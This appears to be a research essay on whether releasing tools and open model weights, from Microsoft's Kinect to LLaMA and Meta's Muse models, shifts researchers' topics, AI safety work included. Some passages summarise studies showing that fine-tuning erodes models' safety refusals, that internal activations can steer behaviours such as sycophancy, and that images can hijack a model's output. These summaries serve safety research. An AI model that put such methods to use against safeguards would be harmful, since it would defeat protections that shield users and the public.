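Removing legal restrictions made mice and genes easier to use, while Microsoft's Kinect made research easier by automating part of the work. The Kinect went on sale in November 2010 as an Xbox 360 accessory that tracked players' movements in three dimensions. Hackers soon wrote and shared software that connected it to other devices. Engineers who had written complicated programs to extract movement from camera images could now buy a sensor that did much of this.

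Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, followed computer scientists and electrical engineers before and after the launch. They separated researchers who had already published on motion sensing from those who hadn't. They measured topics with software that groups papers by patterns of words rather than by predefined categories. Their approach addresses a weakness of the mouse study by showing whether individual researchers changed their own range of topics.

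Experienced motion-sensing researchers and newcomers to the field both published more, worked on a wider range of topics and moved away from their earlier lines of research. The changes were larger among newcomers. One newcomer, who had worked on sound waves, began combining sound and video to detect seizures in infants. An experienced motion-sensing researcher adapted vision software to diagnose malaria and identify tumours. Newcomers also published more work that did not involve motion sensing, so the sensor did not simply draw them away from their old subjects.

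Among experienced researchers, the specialists who had concentrated most on motion sensing gained the most, even though a device that does an expert's job could have made their skills less valuable and driven some of them out of the field. One researcher told Furman and Teodoridis that attention had moved from capturing shape and motion to using the information in robots and artificial intelligence. Ready-made sparse autoencoders could have a similar effect in interpretability, where researchers who used to train these tools could spend their time applying them to new questions.

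In one respect, Kinect is better evidence than most releases of AI research tools. Microsoft designed it for games, so the company was not trying to direct engineers towards studying infant seizures or malaria, whereas a lab that publishes interpretability tools usually hopes to encourage interpretability research.

### How far the results apply to AI models

The strongest similarity is that all of these researchers depended on something few of them could make. An academic who could not borrow a Cre-lox mouse faced 18 months of work and a possible patent dispute, and one who cannot download a large model has even less chance of training an equivalent. In each case, access also widened on a date that ordinary researchers did not choose. It is therefore reasonable to expect that releasing a model's weights will increase research that needs weights, and that many of the people doing it will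 be new to such research.

The formal agreement on Onco mice did little for basic research because scientists could already get the mice. Outsiders could likewise download several language models before LLaMA, so the effect might vary between releases and should be largest on questions that researchers could not answer with the older models.

These findings are hard to apply to AI safety because the labs keep better models than the ones they release. Once the Cre-lox agreement took effect, a university scientist could work with the same mouse as DuPont. Celera's paying customers had early access to sequences, but everyone else had the same sequences by 2003. A researcher who downloads an open model may still be several months behind the labs, and may worry that a finding will not hold for newer models. This gives the researcher a reason to avoid questions that a lab could answer sooner with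 a stronger model. Access would then increase outside research but push it away from the labs' topics, an effect that the mouse and genome studies could not have shown.

These studies also don't compare the research topics of universities with those of companies, so their findings on variety don't show whether the two converged or diverged. In the mouse study, 97.5% of citing papers had at least one author from a public institution, which left hardly any purely commercial research to compare.

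The economists could also compare the same mouse or gene before and after access opened, which most model releases do not allow. Each mouse's article had been collecting citations before the terms changed. LLaMA was new when outsiders first received its weights, so there is no record of how they used it while it was closed. A rise in research with LLaMA could reflect the quality of the model as well as access to its weights. GPT-2 is closer to the mouse experiment because OpenAI withheld the weights of the largest version for about nine months after describing it. However, that is a short time to observe researchers' choice of topics, and they could already download a smaller version.

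The timing is hard to apply to AI because the two fields move at different speeds. The larger effect on mouse research appeared about five years after the agreements. On the same timetable, the larger effect of LLaMA would not appear until 2028. AI researchers publish faster than mouse geneticists, so they should respond sooner, but their models also go out of date sooner. Llama 2 came out five months after LLaMA, whereas scientists were still taking up the mice covered by the agreements years later. An analyst who counted only papers on the original LLaMA might see a brief rise and then a fall, even if researchers had moved permanently into white-box work on its successors.

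A study that tracks only people who worked on AI safety before a release can show whether they changed topics, but it misses anyone the release drew into the field. Furman and Teodoridis could observe such newcomers because their sample included engineers who had never published on motion sensing. A comparable study of LLaMA would need to start with researchers in neighbouring subjects, such as computer security and linguistics, and record what they were working on before February 2023.

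## LLaMA: an event study of research activity after a release

No published study appears to have tracked who moved into AI safety, or changed topic within it, after the release of LLaMA. The closest is by Habibi, who compared language-model researchers' contributions to GitHub, a code-sharing site, before and after the release. Contributions rose steeply, but the study doesn't show what the researchers were working on. Papers that used Llama models give some idea of the topics, though not of what their authors would have studied otherwise.

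### Two releases and a leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 under a non-commercial research licence. It invited applications from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories, and decided on them case by case. These controls lasted until 3 March, when someone uploaded the model to 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone asked Meta to add the leaked download link to its GitHub page. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company would keep its open research practices.

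On 18 July, Meta (2023) released Llama 2 free of charge for research and commercial use, but users had to provide contact details and accept the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which hardly concerned academics, but two other conditions could affect research. Users could not use Llama 2's output to improve any language model outside the Llama 2 family, so a university group could not make Pythia safer by training it on Llama 2's answers. The acceptable-use policy also prohibited generating disinformation, with no exception listed for research, so a cautious university might hesitate to approve a study of how readily the model produces it.

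Requests came faster under Llama 2's easier terms. Meta received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA in the almost five months before it announced Llama 2. Llama 2 drew more than 150,000 download requests in about a week, according to Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023). Many of those requests probably came from businesses and hobbyists, so the totals are weak evidence of researchers' interest.

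The leak makes it hard to establish who got access to the first LLaMA and when. Meta handled applications individually, so approved researchers got the weights at different times. From 3 March anyone could download them, but some university groups may have refused to work with a leaked copy, and others may have used one without mentioning it in their papers. In June, the leaders of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) asked Meta how many researchers it had approved. The figure of 100,000 that Meta gave in July counts requests rather than approvals.

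Without the leak, an analyst could have compared approved applicants with people still waiting for a decision. If approved applicants wrote 10 more papers because of LLaMA, and those still waiting wrote 6 more because many had downloaded the leaked copy, the comparison would put the effect at 4 papers instead of 10. The leak does help an analyst in one way. Meta did not choose its date, so the company's reasons for releasing LLaMA in late February can't explain why everyone could get it on 3 March. But the two dates are only seven days apart, so weekly data can barely separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of the leak.

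### How Habibi measured the response

Habibi compared about 6,400 language-model researchers with about 4,800 people who contributed to 20 code repositories unrelated to AI. This comparison doesn't require knowing who had permission to use LLaMA. Habibi left out Meta's employees, who already had the model.

The outcome was the number of contributions each person made on GitHub each week. A contribution can be a commit, which is a saved change to code, but it can also be a proposed change to someone else's project or a report of a fault. The method is difference-in-differences, which in its standard regression form is

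Y(i,t) = a(i) + g(t) + β × R(i) × P(t) + e(i,t)

Here Y(i,t) is the number of contributions that person i made in week t. The term a(i) is that person's usual level, which keeps prolific programmers from distorting the comparison. The term g(t) covers anything that affects everyone in the same week, such as a public holiday. R(i) is 1 for language-model researchers and 0 for the comparison group, and P(t) is 1 for weeks after the release and 0 for weeks before it. The term e(i,t) is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β is the change in the researchers' weekly contributions after the release, minus the change in the comparison group's.

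An event study estimates a separate β for each week instead of one for the whole period. This shows whether the gap between the groups was already changing before the release, and how quickly it changed afterwards.

### What happened to coding activity

Language-model researchers contributed less than expected in the first week and more in the weeks that followed. Habibi's main estimate is that their contributions rose about 120% above their pre-release average. The estimate was about 135% for academics and 89% for researchers in industry. Commits to public repositories rose mainly among academics.

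The timing of the leak makes the first-week dip less puzzling. The week from 24 February ended at about the time the leaked copy appeared, so only applicants whom Meta had approved quickly could have worked with the weights that week. Some researchers may have stopped coding to read about the new model or plan projects with it. The later rise came when anyone could get LLaMA, as the access explanation predicts, although other events in the same weeks could have produced the same pattern.

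Habibi also used synthetic difference-in-differences, a method that gives more weight to members of the comparison group whose activity followed a similar path to the researchers' before the release. For example, if the researchers had become steadily busier since the autumn, a programmer outside AI who had also become busier would count for more than one whose activity had stayed flat. Habibi estimated a rise in activity with every method, but its size ranged from about 40% to 140% depending on the method.

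Habibi cautions that the researchers' activity may already have been on a different trend from the comparison group's. If it had grown by an extra 2% of its earlier average each week, it would have been 20 points higher after ten weeks even if Meta had released nothing. The recent launch of ChatGPT is an obvious reason for such a trend. Reweighting the comparison group can reduce this problem, but it can't correct for a new event that affected only people who work on AI.

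There were at least two such events within three weeks. Habibi's shorter analysis ends just before one of them, the release of GPT-4, but still includes the other, along with the week of the dip. On 1 March, two days before the leak, OpenAI let companies build ChatGPT into their own products through a programming interface, as Kahn (2023) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for business customers*. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* announced that the cost of running ChatGPT had fallen by 90% since December and that customers would benefit from the savings. Language-model researchers had much more reason than people who maintained unrelated software to start writing code for the new interface that week.

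These products could also have raised the number of contributions by helping people write code. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (2024) used the October 2021 launch of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, as a natural experiment. Copilot supported Python but not R, and its availability increased contributions to open-source projects by 28% to 40%. If language-model researchers adopted ChatGPT and GPT-4 as coding assistants sooner than the comparison group did, some of Habibi's estimate would reflect faster programming rather than more research.

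Habibi also had no data on which researchers used LLaMA, so the 120% is an average over users and non-users, which makes it harder to attribute to LLaMA alone. Suppose that a quarter of the researchers used the model, that they had been as active as everyone else beforehand, and that the others did not change. The users' contributions would then have had to rise by 480% to produce the average, or by 160% to produce even the lowest estimate of 40%. Such increases are possible for people who stop all their other work for a new model, but it seems more likely that non-users became more active too. Some may have built on tools that LLaMA's users had written, which would be an indirect effect of the release, and others were probably responding to ChatGPT.

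The gap between academics and industry researchers is more informative about access than the total. Industry researchers also saw the arrival of ChatGPT's new interface and GPT-4, so the 46-percentage-point gap excludes any effect those events had equally on both groups. It could understate the effect of open weights on academics, because Meta also accepted applications from industry laboratories and the leaked weights were available to everyone. It could overstate the effect if academics responded more strongly to ChatGPT, or if companies told their staff to keep new work private. Still, we would expect academics to respond more if they had had less access to good models.

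### From activity to topics

Even if LLaMA caused the whole rise, we couldn't infer from it that researchers changed their topics. In the invented example below, a researcher splits ten weekly contributions equally between white-box work and everything else. After the release, the total rises by 120% in both cases.

| Contributions a week (invented) | Before | After, with the same topics | After, with a move to white-box work |
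|---|---|---|---|
| White-box work | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| Other work | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 22 | 22 |

If the topics stayed the same, the release gave the researcher more to do but didn't change how they divided their effort. If the researcher moved to white-box work, its share rose from half of the total to more than three quarters, which would strongly support the access explanation. Habibi's estimate doesn't distinguish between these cases because it covers only the bottom row.

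Much of the information needed to separate them is probably still on GitHub. The Copilot study counted contributions and sorted them by kind, and concluded that open-source projects need deliberate incentives for substantive new features. An analyst could similarly sort Habibi's data by research topic.

The analyst would first collect the names, descriptions and code of each researcher's public repositories. The code usually specifies which model it loads, which would help identify who used LLaMA and so fill the largest gap in the original study. It also shows whether the researcher read the model's activations or only its replies. The analyst could then assign topics with keywords such as "probing" or "unlearning", and group the remaining repositories by similarities in their text. Habibi's paper already uses both keywords and clustering.

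With weekly counts for each topic, the analyst could calculate a triple difference, comparing white-box work with other work in both groups. If both kinds of work rose, that would suggest general excitement about language models, but a rise concentrated in white-box work, particularly in repositories that load LLaMA, would be much harder to explain without the release. The analyst would also need to check whether the same people were already doing white-box work with older models in the months before February 2023.

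The sorted data would still describe universities better than companies, because nobody outside a project can read its private code and public commits rose mainly among academics. Commits are also an uneven measure of effort. An engineer might save 50 small changes in a day, while a student studying bias might upload months of work in a single commit when the paper comes out. Counting the researchers active in each topic every month would reduce this problem. Safety research would also be a small part of the data, so the analyst might need to combine its topics or add researchers who work specifically on safety.

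### Safety research on Llama models

Direct evidence about safety research consists mostly of papers that used the models. *Position* (2025), which argues that the law should make frontier labs release small versions of their models, calls LLaMA's release a natural experiment. The paper counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA derivatives for red-teaming, defences against jailbreaks or interpretability, and claims that several of the resulting tools were later applied to closed frontier models.

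The count shows that researchers found Llama useful, but there is no matching count for the years before the release or for other open models. A count of outsiders' safety research would also need to exclude two of the three kinds of work given as examples. Llama Guard is a safety filter that Meta built itself, and LLAMAFUZZ uses a language model to find bugs in ordinary software, which is computer security rather than AI safety. The third example, sparse autoencoders trained on Llama models, is interpretability research.

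Individual papers from 2023 and 2024 show more clearly what the weights made possible. Some of the earliest concerned **internal representations**, the patterns of activation that correspond to things such as whether a statement is true. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, June 2023) used LLaMA-family models to study why a model may give a false answer even when its activations contain information about the true one. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish true answers from false ones using the activations of each attention head, a component that moves information between words. As the model wrote, they shifted the activations of the heads with the most accurate probes in the direction associated with true answers. On a test of common misconceptions, this raised the proportion of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version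 of LLaMA that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Shifting the activations too far made the answers less helpful.

That experiment needed a model's activations, and it appeared less than four months after the leak, so the timing fits the access explanation. But researchers were already studying the topic. In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, in which they looked for a representation of truth in older open models such as GPT-J. LLaMA gave this line of research a more capable model and may have attracted more people to it.

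Llama 2's chat versions suited questions about trained behaviour. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues gave the model pairs of examples that differed only in whether the answer showed a chosen behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of answer. Adding that average while the model responded to new questions made the behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common. The team included researchers from Anthropic and from universities. Anthropic's staff had their own closed model to study, so their choice of Llama 2 suggests that open models also helped lab researchers publish and work with outsiders. An increase in shared topics after a release could come partly from such collaborations.

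Research on the **durability of safety training** depended more on Llama 2 than on the first LLaMA, because the original models had little safety training to test. The Senate subcommittee complained in its letter that LLaMA would write a deceptive request for money that ChatGPT refused. Llama 2 came with chat versions that Meta had trained to refuse such requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether those refusals would survive further training. They found that even ordinary instruction-following examples could weaken them, though less than harmful examples did. A company that adapts a chat model to its own customers could therefore make it less safe without meaning to.

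Qi and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, using OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service. OpenAI launched that service in August 2023, about five weeks after the release of Llama 2, so researchers gained access through open weights and through a company's interface at almost the same time. If the number of papers on durability rose that autumn, we could not tell from the dates alone which change was responsible. Researchers have also used Llama models to develop and compare attacks on safeguards, which they could partly study through interfaces too.

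Unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model, usually means changing its weights, so outsiders can do little of it without an open model. Eldan and Russinovich, of Microsoft, reported an early attempt in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to stop producing content from the Harry Potter books, and its performance on standard tests barely changed. They also published the altered model, so others could check the claim. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Lynch, Guo and colleagues found that it still answered questions about the books about as well as the original. They also found much the same information in its activations as before, which they could not have learned from its replies alone.

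Other academics looked for a cleaner test. For *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University invented 200 fictional authors and taught their biographies to models, including a version of Llama 2. They then tried to remove some of the biographies and compared the result with a model that had never learned them. None of the standard methods they tried worked well. Open weights let academics work on unlearning, and the doubtful result from Microsoft gave them a reason to study it. They ended up on the same topic as the company's researchers, although much of their work showed that the problem remained unsolved.

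Meta said it hoped LLaMA would help researchers reduce problems such as bias. Much research on bias doesn't need model weights. For *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted a psychological test in which people pair names or groups with words. They gave it to eight models, including GPT-4 and versions of Llama 2. Using only the models' replies, they found stereotyped associations even in models that avoided openly biased statements. Lu and Rimsky did need the weights for *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024), because they changed Llama 2's activations. They found that training on human feedback had made the model's internal representations of different biases, such as those about race and gender, more alike.

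An analyst who classified both papers only as bias research would see no change of topic, even though Lu and Rimsky's method depended on open weights. A fair test of LLaMA's effect would therefore have to classify papers by method as well as subject. It would also have to account for Meta's encouragement, because the company launched a programme for academics on the same day as Llama 2 and planned for its members to form a shared research agenda. If those academics later moved closer to Meta's topics, the programme might have influenced them as much as the weights did.

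## Counts of which models researchers use and what they do with them

The papers on Llama show what particular researchers did with open weights, but finding out how common each kind of work is requires reading or classifying many papers. Two studies have done this for language models in general, one recording what researchers did with a model and the other which model they used. Neither separates AI safety from other research, so both give only indirect evidence about safety topics.

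### What researchers do with weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) looked for work that researchers can do with open models but not with closed ones. The three work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They chose eight families of open models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen. For each family, they took up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. They collected about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024, and 258 of them described work that required the weights.

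| Use | What it involves | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training on a fairly small set of examples | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examination | Analysing weights, activations or other internals | 27% | In a very limited form |
| Compression | Shrinking a model so that it needs less memory or computing | 27% | No |
| Modification | Other changes, such as editing a layer to resist jailbreaks | 16% | No |
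| Continued pretraining | Adding general knowledge with large amounts of new text | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merging models, or joining a language model to one that handles images | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measuring how a model runs on particular chips | 1% | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things.

The same team reviewed about 200 papers on closed models and found 137 that used them. In 129 of these, researchers prompted GPT-4 or Claude 3, which means they sent the model text and studied the reply. None of those 129 involved fine-tuning. The team knew that OpenAI sold a fine-tuning service, so they searched for papers that used it and found the other eight.

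That service shows the risk of planning research around a company's interface. During the project, OpenAI cut the limit on uploaded training data from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes. A doctoral student with a 900-megabyte dataset would have had to shrink it or ask OpenAI for an exception.

The percentages in the table show what access to weights permits, but not what the same researchers would have done without it. Miller and colleagues included only papers that needed weights. They left out papers that only prompted an open model, so the table has no row for prompting, however common it may be. We also can't conclude that about half of all research on open models needs weights, because many of the excluded papers mentioned a model without using it.

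In one of their examples, researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry questions, and one of these beat GPT-4 on many chemistry tasks. Without open weights, the group might have tested GPT-4's knowledge of chemistry by prompting it, which would have changed their method but not their topic, or they might have given up on chemistry. A sample that includes only researchers who had access to open weights can't show how often researchers abandon a topic because they lack access.

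The categories also describe what researchers did to a model, but not why. Fine-tuning includes both unlearning and teaching a model Chinese characters. Examination includes attacks that exploit a model's gradients, and prompting includes tests for jailbreaks and bias as well as tests of coding ability. The 67% would be the same if every team in the sample that fine-tuned a model for chemistry had worked on unlearning instead.

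Some of the 258 papers are clearly safety research. A team in Singapore identified layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models that mattered for refusing harmful requests, then edited them to resist jailbreaks. Another team used a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. CSET has published its list of papers and annotations, so an analyst could label each paper's research purpose by hand. But the list has only 242 unique papers, and if a tenth of them concerned safety, the analyst would have about 24 spread over six years.

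Academics wrote or co-wrote 87% of the papers, and company researchers 50%. Miller and colleagues think academics have the larger share mainly because they are more likely than company researchers to publish. About 35% of the papers had authors from both universities and companies. Like the collaborations on Llama 2, these papers raise the measured overlap because each one adds the same topic to both groups' totals.

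The choice of models also affects the results. Miller and colleagues picked model families that were popular and scored well on standard tests. None of these families came with its training data, so the 27% of papers that examined a model's internals include little research on how training data produces a behaviour.

### BERT as a research subject

A released model can also become a research subject, as Google's BERT did. The study of how it works is called BERTology. Besiroglu and colleagues searched five years of NeurIPS conference papers for BERT and two models derived from it, then judged whether each paper studied them. They counted papers that adapted BERT's design, investigated some part of it, or tested how it responded to changes in its input, but not papers that used BERT only as a baseline for a new model. Even by this strict definition, about 3% of all NeurIPS papers in 2021 studied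 BERT.

Few academics could have trained BERT themselves. Besiroglu and colleagues note that training even a medium-sized or large version could cost more than an academic project could afford. Researchers who wanted to know what a particular part of BERT did needed BERT itself, although a similar model would have been enough for broader questions about how such networks process language.

BERT also shows why the access and productivity explanations are hard to separate. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that a widely used open model can set standards for a field and leave little room for competing ones. Because BERT was popular, a student who studied it in 2021 could compare the results with those of dozens of other papers from the same conference. The student would probably have learned less from the same amount of work on an obscure model. Students asked why they chose BERT might mention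 only productivity, although the release had made the choice possible.

### Which models researchers choose

For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Zackary Dunivin of the University of Stuttgart searched 21 million full-text articles from all sciences for the names of language models. Dunivin found 157,446 papers, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used at least one.

Dunivin used three classifiers to discard false matches:

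- The first checks whether an ambiguous word refers to a model at all. "Solar" usually means solar energy, but there is also a language model called SOLAR.
- The second separates use from mention. A sentence reporting that the authors tested Llama counts as use, and a sentence about somebody else's test of Llama does not. About a fifth of the papers that named a real model dropped out at this step.
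- The third removes statements in which authors disclose that they used a tool such as ChatGPT to prepare the manuscript. Without it, a biologist who asked ChatGPT to correct some grammar would count as having used GPT for research.

Dunivin trained the classifier to distinguish use from mention on 1,500 passages labeled by another language model, after checking that model's labels against 150 passages coded by hand. The classifier agreed with the labels on 89% of the passages it had not seen in training. A paper counts as using a model if the classifier labels even one passage as use, so an article that discusses Llama ten times without using it has ten chances to be misclassified. These errors probably matter little for the large changes over time, but they make the figures for rarely used models less certain.

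Dunivin separates papers that used one family of models from papers that used several. A paper that compares models may include Llama only because reviewers expect it, so papers that use a single family show more clearly what researchers preferred. The table gives the shares for the first half of 2026.

| Model family | Developer | Weights | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
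| GPT | OpenAI | Closed | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Mostly open | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | Meta | Open | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini | Google | Closed | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude | Anthropic | Closed | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Open | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | Google | Open | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | Mostly open | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Open | 0.7% | 6.4% |
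| Kimi | Moonshot AI | Open | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Other open families | Various | Open | 7.0% | 31.2% |
| Any open family | | | 44.0% | 87.2% |

In 2023, GPT appeared in 80.9% of the papers that used one family. Its share has since fallen by almost half, and most of that loss has gone to open models. Chinese models make up about 60% of the open models in these papers, and Qwen alone makes up half. Llama reached 12.0% in 2025 before falling to 8.6%.

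Dunivin recorded which model each paper used but not whether the researchers downloaded it, so the 44.0% for open families is not a measure of how many papers did white-box work. A psychologist who sends questions to Qwen through a hosting company's interface, for example, counts as a user of an open model without handling its weights. GPT's continued popularity shows that many researchers don't need weights. Miller and colleagues explain that such researchers may prefer closed models because they are often more capable and require no hardware setup.

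Dunivin then tested whether location was related to the use of open models, using 48,129 papers that relied on one model family and had a known country for the first or last author. Papers from Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open model as papers with no visible link to China, after adjusting for publication date and field. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 30% of comparable papers from elsewhere used an open model, about 49% of papers from Chinese institutions would.

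A preference for openness would be one explanation, for instance if Chinese researchers cared more about letting others repeat their experiments. In that case they should choose open models from other countries more often too. Dunivin estimated the shares separately for 2026:

| Model chosen (adjusted, 2026) | Chinese institution | No visible link to China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open model | 37.1% | 9.2% |
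| Other open model | 15.0% | 18.5% |

Researchers at Chinese institutions were four times as likely to choose a Chinese open model, and slightly less likely to choose any other open model. This suggests that they chose Qwen for something other than its openness, such as its low price, its ability in Chinese or easy access from China. Dunivin can't tell these motives apart.

Location data is especially incomplete for papers that used only Qwen. Dunivin could establish an author's country for 39.5% of those from 2026. Among papers with known locations, open-model use was 35.8% in 2026, compared with 44.0% in the full set. Including the missing papers could widen or narrow the difference between China and elsewhere. Open-model use has also grown outside China. Among papers with known locations, it has risen 23.1 points since 2023. Papers from Chinese institutions contributed 10.2 points of that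 rise, and papers with no visible link to China contributed 9.2.

If researchers pick models for cost and convenience, open weights may affect their topics by accident. A student who chooses Qwen because it is cheap can also read its activations, and may start asking questions that couldn't be studied with GPT. That would be an access effect, even though the student didn't choose Qwen for its access. Dunivin's data can't show how often this happens, because it doesn't record what each student studied before.

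It is also unclear whether safety researchers choose models the way other scientists do. Among papers that used one family, 12.3% were mainly about medicine, and a hospital team that summarises patient records has different needs from a group that studies deception. Safety researchers might favour a family such as Gemma for its interpretability tools. Dunivin has published the list of model names and the classifiers. An analyst could run them on the safety papers that Silva identified to find out which models safety researchers use and whether their choices changed after each release.

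### Meta's turn to closed models

Llama's decline overlapped with a policy change at Meta that could serve as an experiment in the opposite direction. If publishing weights draws outsiders into white-box work, some of them should leave it when weights are withheld.

Meta moved away from open releases in stages. RedMonk notes that Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, a large Llama model, and that its next flagship, Muse Spark, was closed at its launch in spring 2026. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) links the change to Meta falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

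The company soon partly reversed course, announcing Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters under a standard open-source licence, on 10 August 2026. The Indian Express reported that developers could already download it, but RedMonk described the weights as still to come. An analyst would need to settle the release date before using it in an event study.

On 15 October, Meta released the weights of a far larger model, with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Meta has since launched a smaller model, Muse Ember, which *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents as a cheap option for repetitive work such as reading long documents. After Muse Spark launched, outsiders waited only until August for a new open model from Meta, and until October for a version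 of the flagship.

The closed period can't by itself explain Llama's decline, because part of the decline came first. Among papers that used several families, Llama's share peaked at 58.7% in 2024 and had dropped to 41.3% by the first half of 2026. Among papers that used one family, its share peaked in 2025, but that still left too little time for the closed period to explain the decline. Dunivin's data stops in June 2026, a few months after Meta launched Muse Spark, and many papers from those months must describe earlier experiments.

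A simpler explanation for the fall in Llama's share is that Qwen and DeepSeek improved quickly, which gave researchers less reason to stay with Llama. Mistral's share of the papers that used several families also fell, from 20.6% to 12.1%, though Mistral made no comparable change of policy. The number of papers using Llama may not have fallen at all, because the totals were growing. If researchers published 40% more single-family papers a month in 2026 than in 2025, a drop in Llama's share from 12.0% to 8.6% would leave the number using Llama unchanged.

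Researchers also lose less access when a developer keeps its new models closed than they gained when it released earlier ones. They kept the Llama weights they had already downloaded, so a group studying refusals in Llama 3 could continue. A group that wanted a newer model could use Qwen or Gemma. Even the access explanation therefore predicts little change in topics, so finding no change would not be evidence against it.

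A better test would follow people who did white-box work on Llama before 2026 and record what they did next. Those who moved to Qwen and kept their topic would show that Meta's weights were replaceable, while those who gave up white-box work would support the access explanation, particularly if they worked where Chinese models were hard to use. Such places may become more common, since the White House suggested in July 2026 that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, according to RedMonk. If a ban extended to universities, researchers there would lose many of the substitutes that made Meta's change easy to adapt to.

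Muse Spark could provide a comparison that LLaMA did not, because it was closed for several months before Meta released weights for a version of it. An analyst could compare what outsiders studied with it before and after October 2026, much as economists compared research on the same mice before and after the licences changed. But Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the open version extra safety training, so a change in how often the model refuses requests might come from that training rather than from the change in access.

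A model's size may also limit how researchers respond to its release. Most of the open models in Miller and colleagues' study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and models of that size can usually run on one or a few graphics processors. To run Muse Spark Open on a desktop, Meta suggests using two Mac Studio computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. A compressed copy of Muse Glimmer fits in less than 20 gigabytes, so a typical university group is more likely to study Glimmer than Spark, even though Spark is the model Meta had kept closed.

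## Comparisons of safety papers from companies and universities

Comparing the labs' and outsiders' agendas requires sorting safety papers by topic and by who wrote them. One study has done this for companies and universities, and an earlier one for companies alone. Neither measures the effect of a release, but they show where the agendas differed and which differences open weights could plausibly reduce.

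### The labs' topics

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included papers on technical ways to develop AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents, provided that one of the companies had put the paper on its website or employed its first author. They found 80 and assigned each to the topic it fitted best.

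The counts for the three labs don't include university papers, so the table below adds figures from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, for a rough comparison. The post used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three large machine-learning conferences since 2019, and found 2,328 about safety. At most about a tenth of these have an author from the three labs. The rest come from elsewhere, including other companies. The table groups the post's categories to match the labs' topics as closely as possible. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses.

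| Topic | Labs' papers, 2022–2024 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness, including red-teaming | 13% | 25% |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | 2% |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1% | 0.2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 2% |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0% | 0.4% |
| Other topics | 13% | 15% |

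On these figures, the two agendas overlap by about 66%, excluding "other topics" because these differ between the two sets. The result depends heavily on how the papers are labelled. Red-teaming could just as well count as evaluation, which would raise the overlap to about 74%. Three quarters of the conference papers date from 2025 and 2026, after the labs' papers, so outsiders could have produced this overlap either by copying the labs a year or two later or by reaching those topics on their own.

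Interpretability takes up a similar share of the company and university papers. Delaney, Guest and Williams suggest that it may suit universities because researchers can improve its techniques without the largest models and the results are easy to publish. If they are right, a more powerful open model should matter less for interpretability than for research on dangerous capabilities, which smaller models may lack. However, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* criticises academics who present findings on models more than a year old as if they described current ones.

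Companies also have their own reasons for choosing a topic. Delaney, Guest and Williams considered whether each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback helps with all three, particularly usefulness, because it makes chatbots more helpful. Universities don't sell chatbots, so if part of the labs' 39% reflects commercial value, a university group that judged the topic only by its promise for safety would work on it less, even with the same access.

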